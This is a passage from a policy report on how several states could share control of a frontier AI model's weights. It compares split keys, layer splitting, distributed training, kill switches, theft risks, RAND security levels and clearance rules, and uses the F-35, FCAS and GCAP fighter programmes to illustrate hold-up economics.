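Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a meaningless fragment of every number and calculate on the fragments. Suppose one weight is 7. B holds 20 and C holds −13, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, B calculates 60 and C calculates −39, and the two results add up to 21, the correct answer. Neither of them needed to know the weight. (Real systems use wrap-round arithmetic, as in Shamir's method, so that a fragment reveals nothing.)

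Additions and multiplications by a known number are this easy. But a language model also has more complex steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, that require the computers to exchange a lot of data.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models or similar models on encrypted or split data. The largest model run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. The paper also uses published results to project how a 70-billion-weight model, which takes tens of milliseconds to produce a token without protection, would perform with it.

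| System | Method | Projected time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with a helper that prepares keys in advance | About 2 minutes | 58 gigabytes, plus 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys |
| PUMA | Three parties holding fragments | About 27 minutes | 21 gigabytes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, partly using encrypted calculation | About 2.3 hours | 18 gigabytes |
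| NEXUS | Encrypted calculation by one server | About 4 hours, or 8 minutes each in a batch of 32 | Not projected |

At two minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take about ten hours. These figures are projections, and the systems rest on such different assumptions that the table is a poor guide to which is best. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 pairs of systems. Still, all four systems in the table are at least a thousand times too slow for ordinary use.

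Small improvements will not close a gap of that size. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a newer two-server system that processed 64 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model in 10.6 seconds, about 15 per cent faster than SIGMA on the same machines. That single pass used up 160 gigabytes of prepared keys, more than the full size of a 70-billion-weight model file. The security proof assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and do not combine their information.

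Some of this research protects the user's data instead of the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, usually to hide the user's question. Fan, Chen and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model this way on one H100 chip (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, 2026). A 128-token input took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 for an earlier method. The server had the weights in readable form throughout. This could eventually let D send tax records to A without revealing them, which would remove one of the main objections to hosted access, but A would still control the model.

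Encrypted calculation might already be useful for rare tasks that can wait overnight, such as checking one answer from a small model. For now, partners who want to share control of a large working model will have to rely on protected hardware or divide the model.

### Giving each state some of the layers

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. If a model has 80 layers, A could hold the first 20, B the next 20, and so on. A request would travel through all four states, and none of them would have the full weights.

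This is much faster than encrypted calculation because each site works with unencrypted numbers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that ran a 70-billion-weight model across the internet at up to six tokens a second, about as fast as most people read.

A participant could still try to collect the whole model gradually, by serving in one position this month and another the next. Long and colleagues propose to prevent this by changing the pieces every 30 seconds in ways that cancel out. For example, suppose one site multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The sites could change these numbers to 12 and 2.5, and later to 3 and 10, and still multiply by 30. A thief who took the 12 at one time and the 10 at another would multiply by 120 instead of 30.

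In tests on a model with about a billion weights, the changes added about 3 per cent to the response time. When the researchers combined layers from different moments, the resulting model was no better than an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch.

The method suits many small participants better than a few states. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small part of the computers. They also simulated the whole network on one machine. With four states, each holds a quarter of the model, and the changes offer no protection if all four sites combine their layers at the same moment. Three colluding states would lack only 20 layers, and they might be able to retrain those for much less than it would cost to train the whole model.

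Each state would also have a veto over everyday use, because the model would stop for everyone if any one of them disconnected. Giving each set of layers to two states would prevent this, but then two states might hold the full model between them. For example, if A and B each held a different half of the layers, and C and D held the same two halves, A and B could run the model together, and so could C and D.

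Nobody could examine the complete weights either. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent some safety evaluations and make a harmful model hard to disable. The partners could still test the model's answers, but to let researchers study its internal workings, they would have to bring the layers together somewhere and decide again who controls that place.

### Distributed training makes more holders

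*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, gives mainly practical reasons for training one model at several sites, though doing so might also seem a natural way to share control of the model. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had working AI chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States, and Europe's chips are scattered across sites too small for frontier training. Distributed training can pool the existing chips, although it doesn't add any. It also spreads the load across several electricity grids and lets more countries benefit from hosting a site.

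The most common methods give every site the whole model. In DiLoCo, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes, each site trains its own full copy on its own data. After as many as 500 steps, the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites, so ordinary long-distance connections can be enough.

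*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way for sites to train a model together without waiting for each other. A central computer collects updates from whichever sites are ready and sends back improved weights. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single synchronised system did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for eight independent groups. Training could survive a political failure in the same way. If A seized its site halfway through, B, C and D could carry on with three copies, provided the central computer was not in A.

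Distributed training therefore protects partners from a cut-off better than any of the arrangements above, but unlike splitting a key, it gives every site a copy it can use alone. With four sites, there are five readable copies, including the one on the central computer. Requiring three of the four sites to agree before the finished model can be decrypted gives little protection if each already has a nearly finished one. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele describe having more host countries as a political advantage, but it also increases the number of countries that could use or publish the model alone.

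Partners could train in protected hardware at every site, so that no host could read its own copy of the weights. But each host would own the machines at its site and could try to break into them, and a single successful break-in would expose the full weights. Partners could also divide the model's layers among the sites during training, so that each site held only part of the model. In simulations by Long and colleagues, the changes that stop stolen pieces from fitting together added only 1.6 per cent to training time. That figure excludes the overhead of dividing the layers, which requires sites to exchange intermediate results constantly, whereas DiLoCo's sites can wait hundreds of steps between exchanges.

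Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest training runs, so these choices are still somewhat theoretical for frontier models. A consortium that intends to use the techniques should first decide whether it is more worried about losing access or about one member acting alone, because the training method it chooses will largely determine which of the two it is protected against.

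### Kill switches

The Forethought proposal would also equip the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to. The switches are meant to deter the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. The proposal does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown, and the switches would not deter it from seizing the project.

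A threshold of four would fit the rest of the design. If six of the nine must agree to decrypt the model, any four can already prevent it from starting, so it makes sense to let any four stop it once it is running.

Machines that stop by default would be a better safeguard against the host than a switch that cuts the power, which the host's engineers could reconnect. The protected hardware could erase its key every week unless six founders sent fresh permission. A government that seized the building would then have only days to defeat the hardware. The partners would need to exempt essential public services, such as hospitals, or give them longer notice, so that they don't lose their software when a founder misses a deadline.

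Stopping the machines also doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. If the American government had copied the weights to another data centre before the shutdown, it could keep using them there. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading training across sites makes an AI system harder to shut down. A kill switch for a model trained with DiLoCo would have to work at every site at about the same time, including those of countries that opposed the shutdown.

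### Two keys for a missile

States have shared control of dangerous technology before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles with nuclear warheads. A British officer had to turn one key to launch a missile, and an American officer had to turn another to arm its warhead. From the 1960s, the United States also fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries. Later versions of these locks stopped working after too many wrong codes.

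These arrangements show that governments will accept a partner's veto over something they consider vital to their defence. Britain accepted one over missiles on its own soil. Hosting a cluster that cannot run the model without B's permission would be a smaller concession for A.

The comparison is limited, mainly because weights, unlike a warhead, can be copied. Two officers had to turn their keys for every launch, but once partners have decrypted a model, anyone who keeps a copy may never need their consent again.

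The missiles' keys were only part of the protection. American personnel also stayed with the warheads in Britain, so a British government that wanted to use one alone would have had to overpower an ally's troops as well as defeat a lock. For a model in A, the equivalent would be engineers and guards from B, C and D who work in the machine hall every day and have the authority to wipe the machines if A tries to remove them.

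## Does shared control make theft of the weights more or less likely?

Stationing engineers and guards from B, C and D in A's machine hall would help protect those partners from A, but it would also give a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe.

Forethought makes two common claims about theft from joint projects. Involving more actors could make the weights harder to protect than in a project run by the United States alone, while involving governments could make them safer than at private companies. A joint project could therefore be safer than a company but less safe than a single government.

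### More partners, more ways in

A theft from a multinational project supports the first claim. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 1974, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, helped to translate documents about a German design. He returned to Pakistan the following year and used what he had learned in its nuclear weapons programme. West Germany had lost its secrets through a foreign firm, and it presumably had little say over whom that firm hired.

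*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. One method is to find a less protected copy of the weights, which makes the main site's security irrelevant. Others are to bribe or blackmail an employee, or to get an agent hired. Each partner that holds the weights adds machines, staff and suppliers, and a thief can target the weakest.

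Suppliers can be a weak point even for a company that specialises in AI systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, an American AI infrastructure company. A day later, the attackers used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and obtained datasets and other customer data.

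### What governments can add

The case for government help is strongest against attacks by other governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies cannot match a state's legally protected secure sites, counter-intelligence services, classified warnings about attackers, and official hackers who can test the defences. Companies also underinvest in security because they pay for it while much of the benefit goes to the public. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security and would gain from the recommendations, but this argument seems sound regardless. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to bring American AI up to RAND's highest security level.

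These arguments support involving a state, but one state may be enough. A's counter-intelligence service can protect the cluster in A whether or not B, C and D help pay for it. The services of B, C and D could vet their own engineers and share warnings, but this probably adds less protection than A's service does. If each partner also receives a readable copy of the weights, its service has a new site to defend.

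Joint control may reduce the number of thieves, because B has less reason to steal a model it can already use. Forethought would give cooperative non-members a similar incentive not to steal by offering them cheap access and a share of the equity. That might satisfy a country that wants a good model for its hospitals, but it would do less to deter a rival that wants the weights to build a better one.

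Whether a joint project adds targets for theft also depends on what the partners would do otherwise. If nine states would each have trained their own frontier model, a joint project with nine copies creates no more targets. But most bridge powers cannot train one alone, so their joint project would create new targets.

### Nine copies or nine key shares

Suppose, for illustration, that each site holding the weights has a 5 per cent chance each year of an outsider breaking in and taking them. If nine states hold readable copies and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. Over five years, it rises to 90 per cent.

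Now suppose the nine states hold only encrypted copies, and a thief needs six of nine key shares to decrypt one. Each holder again has a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing its share to a thief. There are 84 possible groups of six, so the chance of losing exactly six shares is 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, or about 1.1 in a million. Including losses of seven, eight or nine shares barely changes the result.

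The estimate of one in a million is much too optimistic because it covers a single year, and a thief can collect shares over several. If the holders never renew their shares, each has a 23 per cent chance of losing its share within five years, and the chance that a thief gets at least six is about one in 170. Renewing the shares every year, so that old ones can't be combined with new ones, keeps the five-year risk to about six in a million.

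The calculation also assumes that break-ins are independent. But the nine states might all store their shares in the same type of device, run the same software or hire the same contractor. A 1 per cent yearly chance that a flaw in the device exposes every share would raise the total risk to just over 1 per cent, nearly 9,000 times the original figure. A simple precaution is to let no single product protect more than five of the nine shares. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to links between sites, requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers.

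Shared flaws have the opposite effect for readable copies, lowering the estimated risk. If every break-in came from a flaw common to all nine sites, either all of them would leak or none would, and the yearly risk would be 5 per cent instead of 37. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

The biggest omission is the running model, which the partners have to decrypt. If its site has the usual 5 per cent risk, the total is about 5 per cent however well they protect the key, the same as for a single host with a single copy. Splitting the key therefore does little to reduce theft by outsiders, but it lets nine states store the model with almost no extra risk. Much of that advantage would disappear if the model also ran in all nine countries, which Forethought's plan to spread data centres among the founders would allow. With nine running copies to steal, the risk could return to 37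 per cent unless protected hardware reduced it.

By the same arithmetic, government help would have to cut the risk at each site about ninefold, from 5 per cent to below 0.6 per cent, for nine readable copies to be as safe as one copy with a 5 per cent risk. If only eight sites achieved this and the ninth stayed at 5 per cent, the total risk would be about 9 per cent.

### RAND's five security levels

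RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), the plan that preceded the more detailed blueprint for the same laboratory, reproduces RAND's rough estimates of the attackers' budgets.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget per operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
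| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

At SL3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds protected hardware. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storage and eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

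*Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that laboratories' security levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on laptops. A laboratory that allows this fails even SL2, which requires weights to be kept only on servers. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections for its Opus 4 model that were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3, although the announcement described the company's aims, not the results of an outside test.

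In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They thought SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. These estimates suggest that laboratories generally had not yet reached SL3.

Thiergart and colleagues are more ambitious. Their draft standard, from March 2026, is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a laboratory to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. They acknowledge contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that the companies take the problem seriously but not that they have committed to the standard.

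Governments already have buildings and procedures for top-secret information, which RAND uses as a benchmark for SL5. But RAND lists American intelligence agencies among organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A secret archive is also easier to isolate than a model that thousands of officials use every day, and RAND found that more research was needed to run a model for users with SL5 security.

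The draft SL5 standard could also make some forms of joint control difficult. It keeps each group of machines with direct access to the weights inside a single building, behind a deliberately slow connection. At one megabit a second, for example, a written answer can be sent almost instantly, but a 140-gigabyte file takes 13 days. Partners who train one model at several sites may have to exchange updates about as large as the model. Under the standard, they would have to send these on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. States that spread training across their territories for political reasons might therefore have to give up the highest level of security.

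A slow connection does not protect the key, which is short enough for an employee to write on a piece of paper. This is another reason to split the key and to keep each share in a device that never displays it.

### How states share secrets

Governments have shared secrets for decades, usually under a security agreement. Each state promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own, and a table in the agreement or its rules shows which of their classification levels are equivalent. The recipient may not pass the information to a third country without the originator's consent.

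Under these arrangements, each state also vets its own citizens and issues security clearances, which its partners agree to recognise. To see a document, a person with clearance must also need it for their work and meet any nationality limit it carries. Some American documents are open only to US citizens, while others are also open to citizens of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

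Forethought chose those five countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founders are not in the partnership, so the project would need additional arrangements with them or would have to keep some material from them. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members of a European-led laboratory, which could build on the security agreements the EU has with all three.

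Recognising another state's clearances means relying on its judgement. During the Second World War, the United States accepted British assurances about the British scientists who joined its atomic bomb project. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Some of the project's American staff were doing the same, so stricter limits on foreigners would not have stopped all the leaks.

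Classifying a joint model could also change who controls it. If A's operating company produces the weights and A's government classifies them, A may count as the originator. D would then need A's consent before letting a foreign contractor work on its own copy, regardless of what the partners had agreed about ownership. The founding treaty should name the joint body as originator and specify who may classify or declassify the weights.

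### The cost to a research team

Gekker and colleagues describe how intrusive American security clearances are, with investigations that examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version for laboratories, with a new check every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. They also propose that at least two authorised people be present whenever anyone enters the most secure areas. They doubt private checks are enough, because a company cannot use a government's records or legal powers.

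Nationality rules would probably do more damage to hiring. States grant security clearances mainly to their own citizens, and Juijn and colleagues cite a study that found that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain. A European laboratory that accepted only cleared citizens of its member states would exclude many of the people it needs.

EuroHPC's experience is a small warning that nationality rules can make hiring harder. Petropoulos and colleagues criticise the nationality requirements and other hiring conditions that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily. In 2023 it recruited 21 staff, bringing the total to only 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative team and the shortage of specialists, so the nationality rules may have been only part of the problem.

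Secrecy also makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines how to protect methods and know-how, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A useful idea may leak in a short conversation. Preventing such leaks would mean restricting who may talk to whom, and Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and deter talented people from joining.

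A consortium has an additional difficulty because its members partly want the know-how to spread. Petropoulos and colleagues expect scientists to take techniques back to their home institutions and count this as a benefit, but a counter-intelligence officer would see those scientists as a risk. The partners would probably do best to protect the weights strictly and let their own researchers share most methods with each other, except those that are dangerous or unusually valuable.

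Researchers can still use strictly protected weights by running experiments through an interface that returns results but does not let them copy the file. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A good interface makes such a small limit much more practical.

### Two security tiers in "CERN for AI"

Juijn and colleagues propose two tiers to avoid imposing the same secrecy on everyone. The lower tier, at SL1 to SL2, would contain most of the laboratory's research, including work on how models function. Universities and companies could take part in this tier. The upper tier, at SL3 to SL4, would contain models above agreed risk thresholds, some defensive security projects, and a unit that receives reports about dangerous AI capabilities.

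The plan makes SL3 protection for the weights an immediate priority once the project costs billions of euros. Staff in the upper tier would face SL4 measures, such as occasional integrity tests and an advanced programme to detect disloyal employees. A government that wanted access to upper-tier research would first have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. This is one of the plan's best features because it addresses the weakest-partner problem before the partner receives anything.

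In the later blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, teams from partner institutions across Europe would do much of the lower-tier work, while upper-tier projects would almost always use in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. The laboratory would also agree beforehand which advances in AI would trigger wider security clearances, more vetting or greater centralisation. That would be better than drafting the rules in a hurry after an alarming test result.

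The plan by Juijn and colleagues is weak against the best-funded attackers. They expect attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million, although they allow for a later move to SL5. But they also want to spend €30–35 billion over three years, so a state could spend a billion dollars on stealing the resulting model and still save most of the cost of developing it. Thiergart and colleagues plan for that kind of attacker. Since SL5 takes years to build, a laboratory that waits until it has a very valuable model may have to choose between leaving it exposed and keeping it switched off.

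Each firm that licensed the weights under the blueprint would become another place to steal them from, so the laboratory should apply the same security test to these firms as to governments. The laboratory would also need a way to inspect the firms, because a company that passes the test may later change its staff, owners or cloud provider.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares four arrangements for nine states, using the same illustrative 5 per cent yearly risk at each site and treating the sites as independent.

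| Arrangement | Theft by outsiders | Misuse by a member | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host runs the model for everyone | About 5% a year | Mainly the host; it can monitor the others' use | The host can cut off the other eight |
| Each member has a readable copy | About 37% a year | Any member, without the others' knowledge | Nobody can cut off a member that has its own chips |
| Encrypted copies with a six-of-nine key; one site runs the model | About 5% a year, nearly all at the running site | Any six members together, or a host that defeats the protected hardware | Six members can restart the model elsewhere if they have chips; any four can prevent this |
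| Open-weight release | Nothing left to steal | Anyone in the world | Nobody can withdraw the weights |

A split key provides more reliable access than a single host. Suppose each of the nine states has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of losing its share or refusing to use it. The chance that at least four do so, which would prevent decryption, is about one in 1,600. But a dispute could easily lead several allies to refuse together, so the true risk is probably higher.

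Readable copies protect access even better, but they greatly increase the risk of theft and let each member misuse the model alone. The partners could reduce the risk of theft by giving copies only to members that pass a security inspection. They could also mark each copy with small, harmless changes, so that they could trace a leaked file to the member that lost it. A skilled thief might remove these marks by retraining the model, but the chance of being identified would still give members a reason to guard their copies.

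As with a deliberate release, the harm from a theft depends on how far the model is ahead of public ones. If it is well ahead, security deserves more weight than access, even for a small partner like D. D might lose access if it depended on A, but if the model were stolen, D would also be exposed to whatever the thief did with it.

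## How do control terms affect what partners are willing to contribute?

Storing the weights at one well-guarded site gives thieves the fewest targets, but it leaves the other partners dependent on the host for access. A state that expects to lose access later has good reason to pay less at the start, so the arrangement that best prevents theft may also raise the least money.

### The hold-up problem

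Economists have studied this difficulty mostly between companies. Suppose a supplier builds a factory to make parts that only one carmaker can use. Once the factory exists, the carmaker can insist on a lower price, because the supplier has nobody else to sell to. A supplier that expects this will build a smaller factory or none, even if both firms would have gained from a large one. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

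Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the standard theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. In their theory, contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every situation. When a situation arises that the contract does not cover, whoever controls the asset decides what to do. Control therefore improves a party's position in later bargaining, and a party that expects a better position will invest more now.

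In the theory, this control comes with ownership, but with a joint model it comes mostly with custody of the weights, since the operating company in A can stop serving B whatever the agreement says about who owns them. Also, only one party at a time can control a factory, so giving it to the supplier weakens the carmaker, whereas B can have a copy of the weights while A goes on using its own.

Hart and Moore also found that giving two parties a veto over the same asset is usually a mistake, because each can then hold up the other. Later work found exceptions, such as when the partners' money improves the asset itself, as paying for a cluster does. Even so, the finding is a reason to be wary of agreements that require every partner's consent to run the model.

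### What B would pay

Suppose B's share of the cost is 30 and using the finished model is worth 60 to B, in millions or billions of euros. B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will lose access soon after training ends.

Under hosted access, B gets the full 60 if access continues and nothing otherwise. B's expected value is 0.4 × 60 = 24, which is less than 30, so B refuses to join.

Now suppose B receives its own copy of the weights. After a cut-off, the copy would be worth 40, because B would get no updates and would have to find its own chips. The expected value is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48, so B joins. The model and price are the same in both offers.

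Under hosted access, B breaks even when 60 × (1 − p) = 30, where p is the chance of a cut-off, so B will stay out if it thinks p is above 50 per cent. With a copy, B would join even if it were certain of a cut-off, since 40 is more than 30. At a 60 per cent risk, the copy needs to be worth only 10 after a cut-off for B to break even, so a rather old checkpoint might be enough.

The 60 per cent figure is an illustration, and no government can measure the real one. The American cut-off of June 2026 presumably raised many governments' estimates of it, because the cut-off also applied to allies.

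A can also exploit B without cutting anyone off. Once B has spent its 30, A could demand another 50 for continued access. B would pay because access is worth 60 to it, and would end up spending 80 on the model. If the two sides instead settled on half of that 60, B would pay 30 more and gain nothing from the whole project. If B had a copy worth 40, it would lose only 20 by losing access. Settling on half of that would cost B 10 and leave it 20 ahead overall.

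Each extra copy of the weights is another place from which they could leak, which puts the other partners at risk. Suppose the others would lose 100 in total from a leak, and each extra copy raises the chance of one by five percentage points. Each copy then gives them an expected loss of 5, while B's copy brings in 30 and D's brings in 10. If the model were so far ahead of public ones that they would lose 300 from a leak, the expected loss per copy would be 15, and the others would do better to lose D's money than to give D a copy. The smallest contributors therefore have the weakest case for readable copies, although they may be the partners most afraid of a cut-off.

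### Cheaper ways to reassure B

The partners could instead change when B pays. Suppose B pays 10 before training and the other 20 only if its access continues. Its expected payment falls to 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 24 that hosted access is worth to it. The EU's planned purchases from the gigafactories resemble this, because the instalments begin only when a site is ready. But the operating company has to buy chips long before it has a model, so someone must lend it the money. B could also stop paying and try to renegotiate, and then A would be the party held up.

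The partners could instead give B a locked copy that it can decrypt only with the help of two other partners. If there is a 50 per cent chance that two would help after a cut-off, the locked copy is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 36. B would join if it thought the chance of help was at least 25 per cent.

| B's terms | Expected value | Expected payment | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, all paid in advance | 24 | 30 | −6 |
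| Hosted access, 20 of the 30 paid only if access continues | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Locked copy, with an even chance of help | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Readable copy | 48 | 30 | 18 |

The readable copy is best for B, but B would accept any of the last three, so the partners have some flexibility to protect the weights without losing B's contribution.

### Britain, Turkey and the F-35

The evidence is less clear-cut than the theory. The best-known example is General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926, but around 2000 several economists, including Ronald Coase, re-examined the records and disputed that any hold-up had taken place. Joint weapons programmes are a better test here, because the governments involved have quarrelled over software, know-how and the right to make changes.

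Britain joined the American F-35 fighter programme in 2001 with about $2 billion, more than any other foreign partner. By 2006 it feared it would need American help to maintain or upgrade its own jets. That March its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless the United States shared the necessary technology. In May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the jets with "operational sovereignty". Britain signed up for the next phase in December.

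The concession was smaller than it sounded. In 2009 the American programme office confirmed that no partner would get the source code. Britain prepares its jets' data on enemy radars and missiles in a laboratory it shares with Australia on an American air base in Florida. Britain still stayed in the programme, and in June 2025 it announced plans to buy twelve more aircraft.

The timing fits the theory well, since Britain made its demand just before committing to production, when the United States still needed its signature. But Britain might have accepted weaker terms, because British companies had a large share of the work, including the system that lets one version of the jet land vertically, and Britain was planning aircraft carriers for which few other fighters were suitable.

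Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and planned to buy 100 F-35s when it was expelled from the programme in 2019 after refusing to give up its new Russian air-defence system. Turkish factories made some 900 of the aircraft's parts, and American contractors kept buying some of them until 2022 while arranging replacements. The contractors' reliance on these parts gave Turkish firms more time but did not get Turkey any aircraft. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighters from Britain, and at the end of that year it was still negotiating a return to the F-35 programme.

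Better programme terms might not have kept Turkey in, because the United States feared that the Russian radars would help Moscow learn how to detect the jet, but they could have changed what Turkey left with. Iran, by contrast, had received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution, though it never received the eightieth. It kept some of them flying for four decades despite an American embargo on spare parts. Without American support the fighters were worth much less, like B's copy after a cut-off, but still a good deal more than a refund claim.

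### The French-German-Spanish fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The French company Dassault led the work on the fighter itself, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the project's cost at €100 billion.

The German side wanted access to the know-how behind the aircraft so that it could maintain and develop the jet without asking Dassault. Much of that know-how was background, which Dassault had built up over decades of making its own fighters. In 2021 its chief executive, Éric Trappier, asked French senators how the company could protect itself if it shared this knowledge and the programme then ended. This is the hold-up problem, except that the partner contributes knowledge instead of money. Dassault could not take back what Airbus's engineers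 had learned, just as a consortium could not recall a copy of its weights.

An agreement in December 2022 confirmed Dassault as the lead company and protected its know-how, but it did not last. In 2025 Dassault pressed for more authority over the aircraft, including the choice of suppliers. Two mediators, one from each country, tried and failed to rescue the project in March 2026, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Dassault's head continued to argue that the company could build the jet alone and did not want it "co-managed". On 8 June both governments confirmed that the joint fighter project was over. They intend to continue with the "combat cloud", the network meant to connect aircraft and drones.

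Both governments blamed the companies, but the governments had also wanted different aircraft. Rinke reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and that he openly questioned whether his air force needed a new manned fighter at all. So control was one cause among several. It probably mattered more because Dassault believed it had an alternative. A partner that thinks it can manage alone has little reason to accept shared control. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, does not think German industry can manage alone.

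### Italy's complaint

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a rival fighter in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). One company from each country holds a third of the joint venture that will design it, so the three partners are formally equal.

In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Amante and Balmer of Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology and should bring down its "barriers of selfishness". He did not name any technology, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether he was right. The treaty that created the programme's governing body, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recognises in its preamble the importance of sharing data between governments and industry, but a preamble normally does not oblige anyone to hand over a particular file.

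Britain made no public concession that addressed the complaint. In July 2025 the three ministers welcomed the launch of the joint venture and its new headquarters in Reading, England, in a statement published by the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025). The following January, Crosetto told Kington (2026) that nothing had changed and called the alleged secrecy "madness". By then he had ordered Leonardo, the Italian company in the venture, to share its own technology first and see whether the others followed.

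During the same period, Italy's expected bill for designing and developing the jet rose from the €6 billion forecast in 2021 to €18.6 billion. Italy accepted the increase and stayed. In October 2026, the venture opened its first engineering site, in Turin (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

A simple version of the hold-up theory would have predicted a smaller contribution from Italy. Italy's equal stake may explain why it did not contribute less, since a third of the company and an engineering site at home are returns that Britain cannot easily take away. Italy had also already spent a lot, and the collapse of FCAS left it with fewer alternatives. Crosetto's complaints may also have been a way to bargain within a project he did not intend to leave.

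### Germany looks for another partner

Germany has been considering joining GCAP since June. It has not yet paid and can still ask for terms. On 14 November the *Financial Times* reported that Crosetto had opposed Germany's entry as an equal partner and had proposed observer status instead. *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Italian ministry called this account "entirely misleading" and said an observer role was meant to speed up Germany's path to full membership by giving it information at once.

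Linnemann (2026) writes in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that Germany would have no part in designing or developing the jet as an observer, and that Berlin would hardly accept giving up technological and industrial participation. A defence ministry paper reportedly recommends building an aircraft with Sweden and Spain instead (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026). Airbus workers at Manching in Bavaria also reject GCAP, although they want a national project that could admit foreign partners later (Satam, *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*, 2026). Their jobs are at stake, so their opposition is weak evidence of what would be best for the air force.

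Pistorius intends to choose a direction by the end of March 2027. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, while a new German-Swedish aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s. If Germany chose the German-Swedish aircraft, it would accept a delay of at least five years, largely to get a bigger role.

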